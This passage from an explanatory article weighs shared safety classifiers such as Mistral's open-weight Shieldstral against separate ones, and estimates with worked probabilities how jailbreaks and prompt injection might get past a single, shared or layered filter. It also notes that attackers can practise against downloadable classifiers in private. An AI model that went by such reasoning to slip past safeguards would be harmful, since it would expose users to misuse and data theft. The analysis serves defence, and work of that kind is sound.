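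A shared classifier goes further because it is itself a fix. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, an open-weight safety classifier for text and images whose licence allows commercial use. A deployer can put it in front of almost any model, including a downloaded one that its developer no longer updates. If Mistral improves the classifier after a new jailbreak, every deployer can install the new version, which is about as close as AI comes to a software patch shared by many products.

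When a company releases a safety classifier for others to download, attackers can download it too and practise getting past it in private for as long as they like. A developer that keeps its classifier on its own servers can at least watch for repeated attempts and suspend the account.

### When everyone relies on the same defence

If many companies adopt the same classifier, a jailbreak that gets past it may work on all their products. Shared software has caused similar failures for decades. The libwebp flaw affected several major browsers because they all used the same library. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although no attacker was involved.

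How serious this objection is depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose five companies each build a separate classifier, and an attack has a 10% chance of beating any one of them. If the classifiers fail independently, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If the companies all use the same classifier, that chance is 10%, so sharing is much worse by this measure.

But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model to answer. The chance that at least one of five separate classifiers fails is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% for a shared one. For this kind of misuse, a shared classifier is safer unless its popularity leads attackers to put in so much effort that its chance of failing rises above 41%. The example also assumes that all five classifiers are equally good, so companies with poor ones would gain more by switching than it suggests.

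Prompt injection is different because its victims are the users. An attack that gets past a filter used by every email assistant could steal data from all their customers on the same day. Using different filters would limit the damage, though perhaps not by much, because Gray Swan's competitions found that many attacks already work on several companies' models.

Each of the five companies could keep its own classifier and add the shared one, so that an attack would have to get past both. Assuming again that the classifiers fail independently, the chance that the attack gets through at one or more companies falls to about 4%, and the chance that it gets through at all five is one in a million. Running both would take more computing and, unless the two classifiers block the same harmless requests, cause more false alarms.
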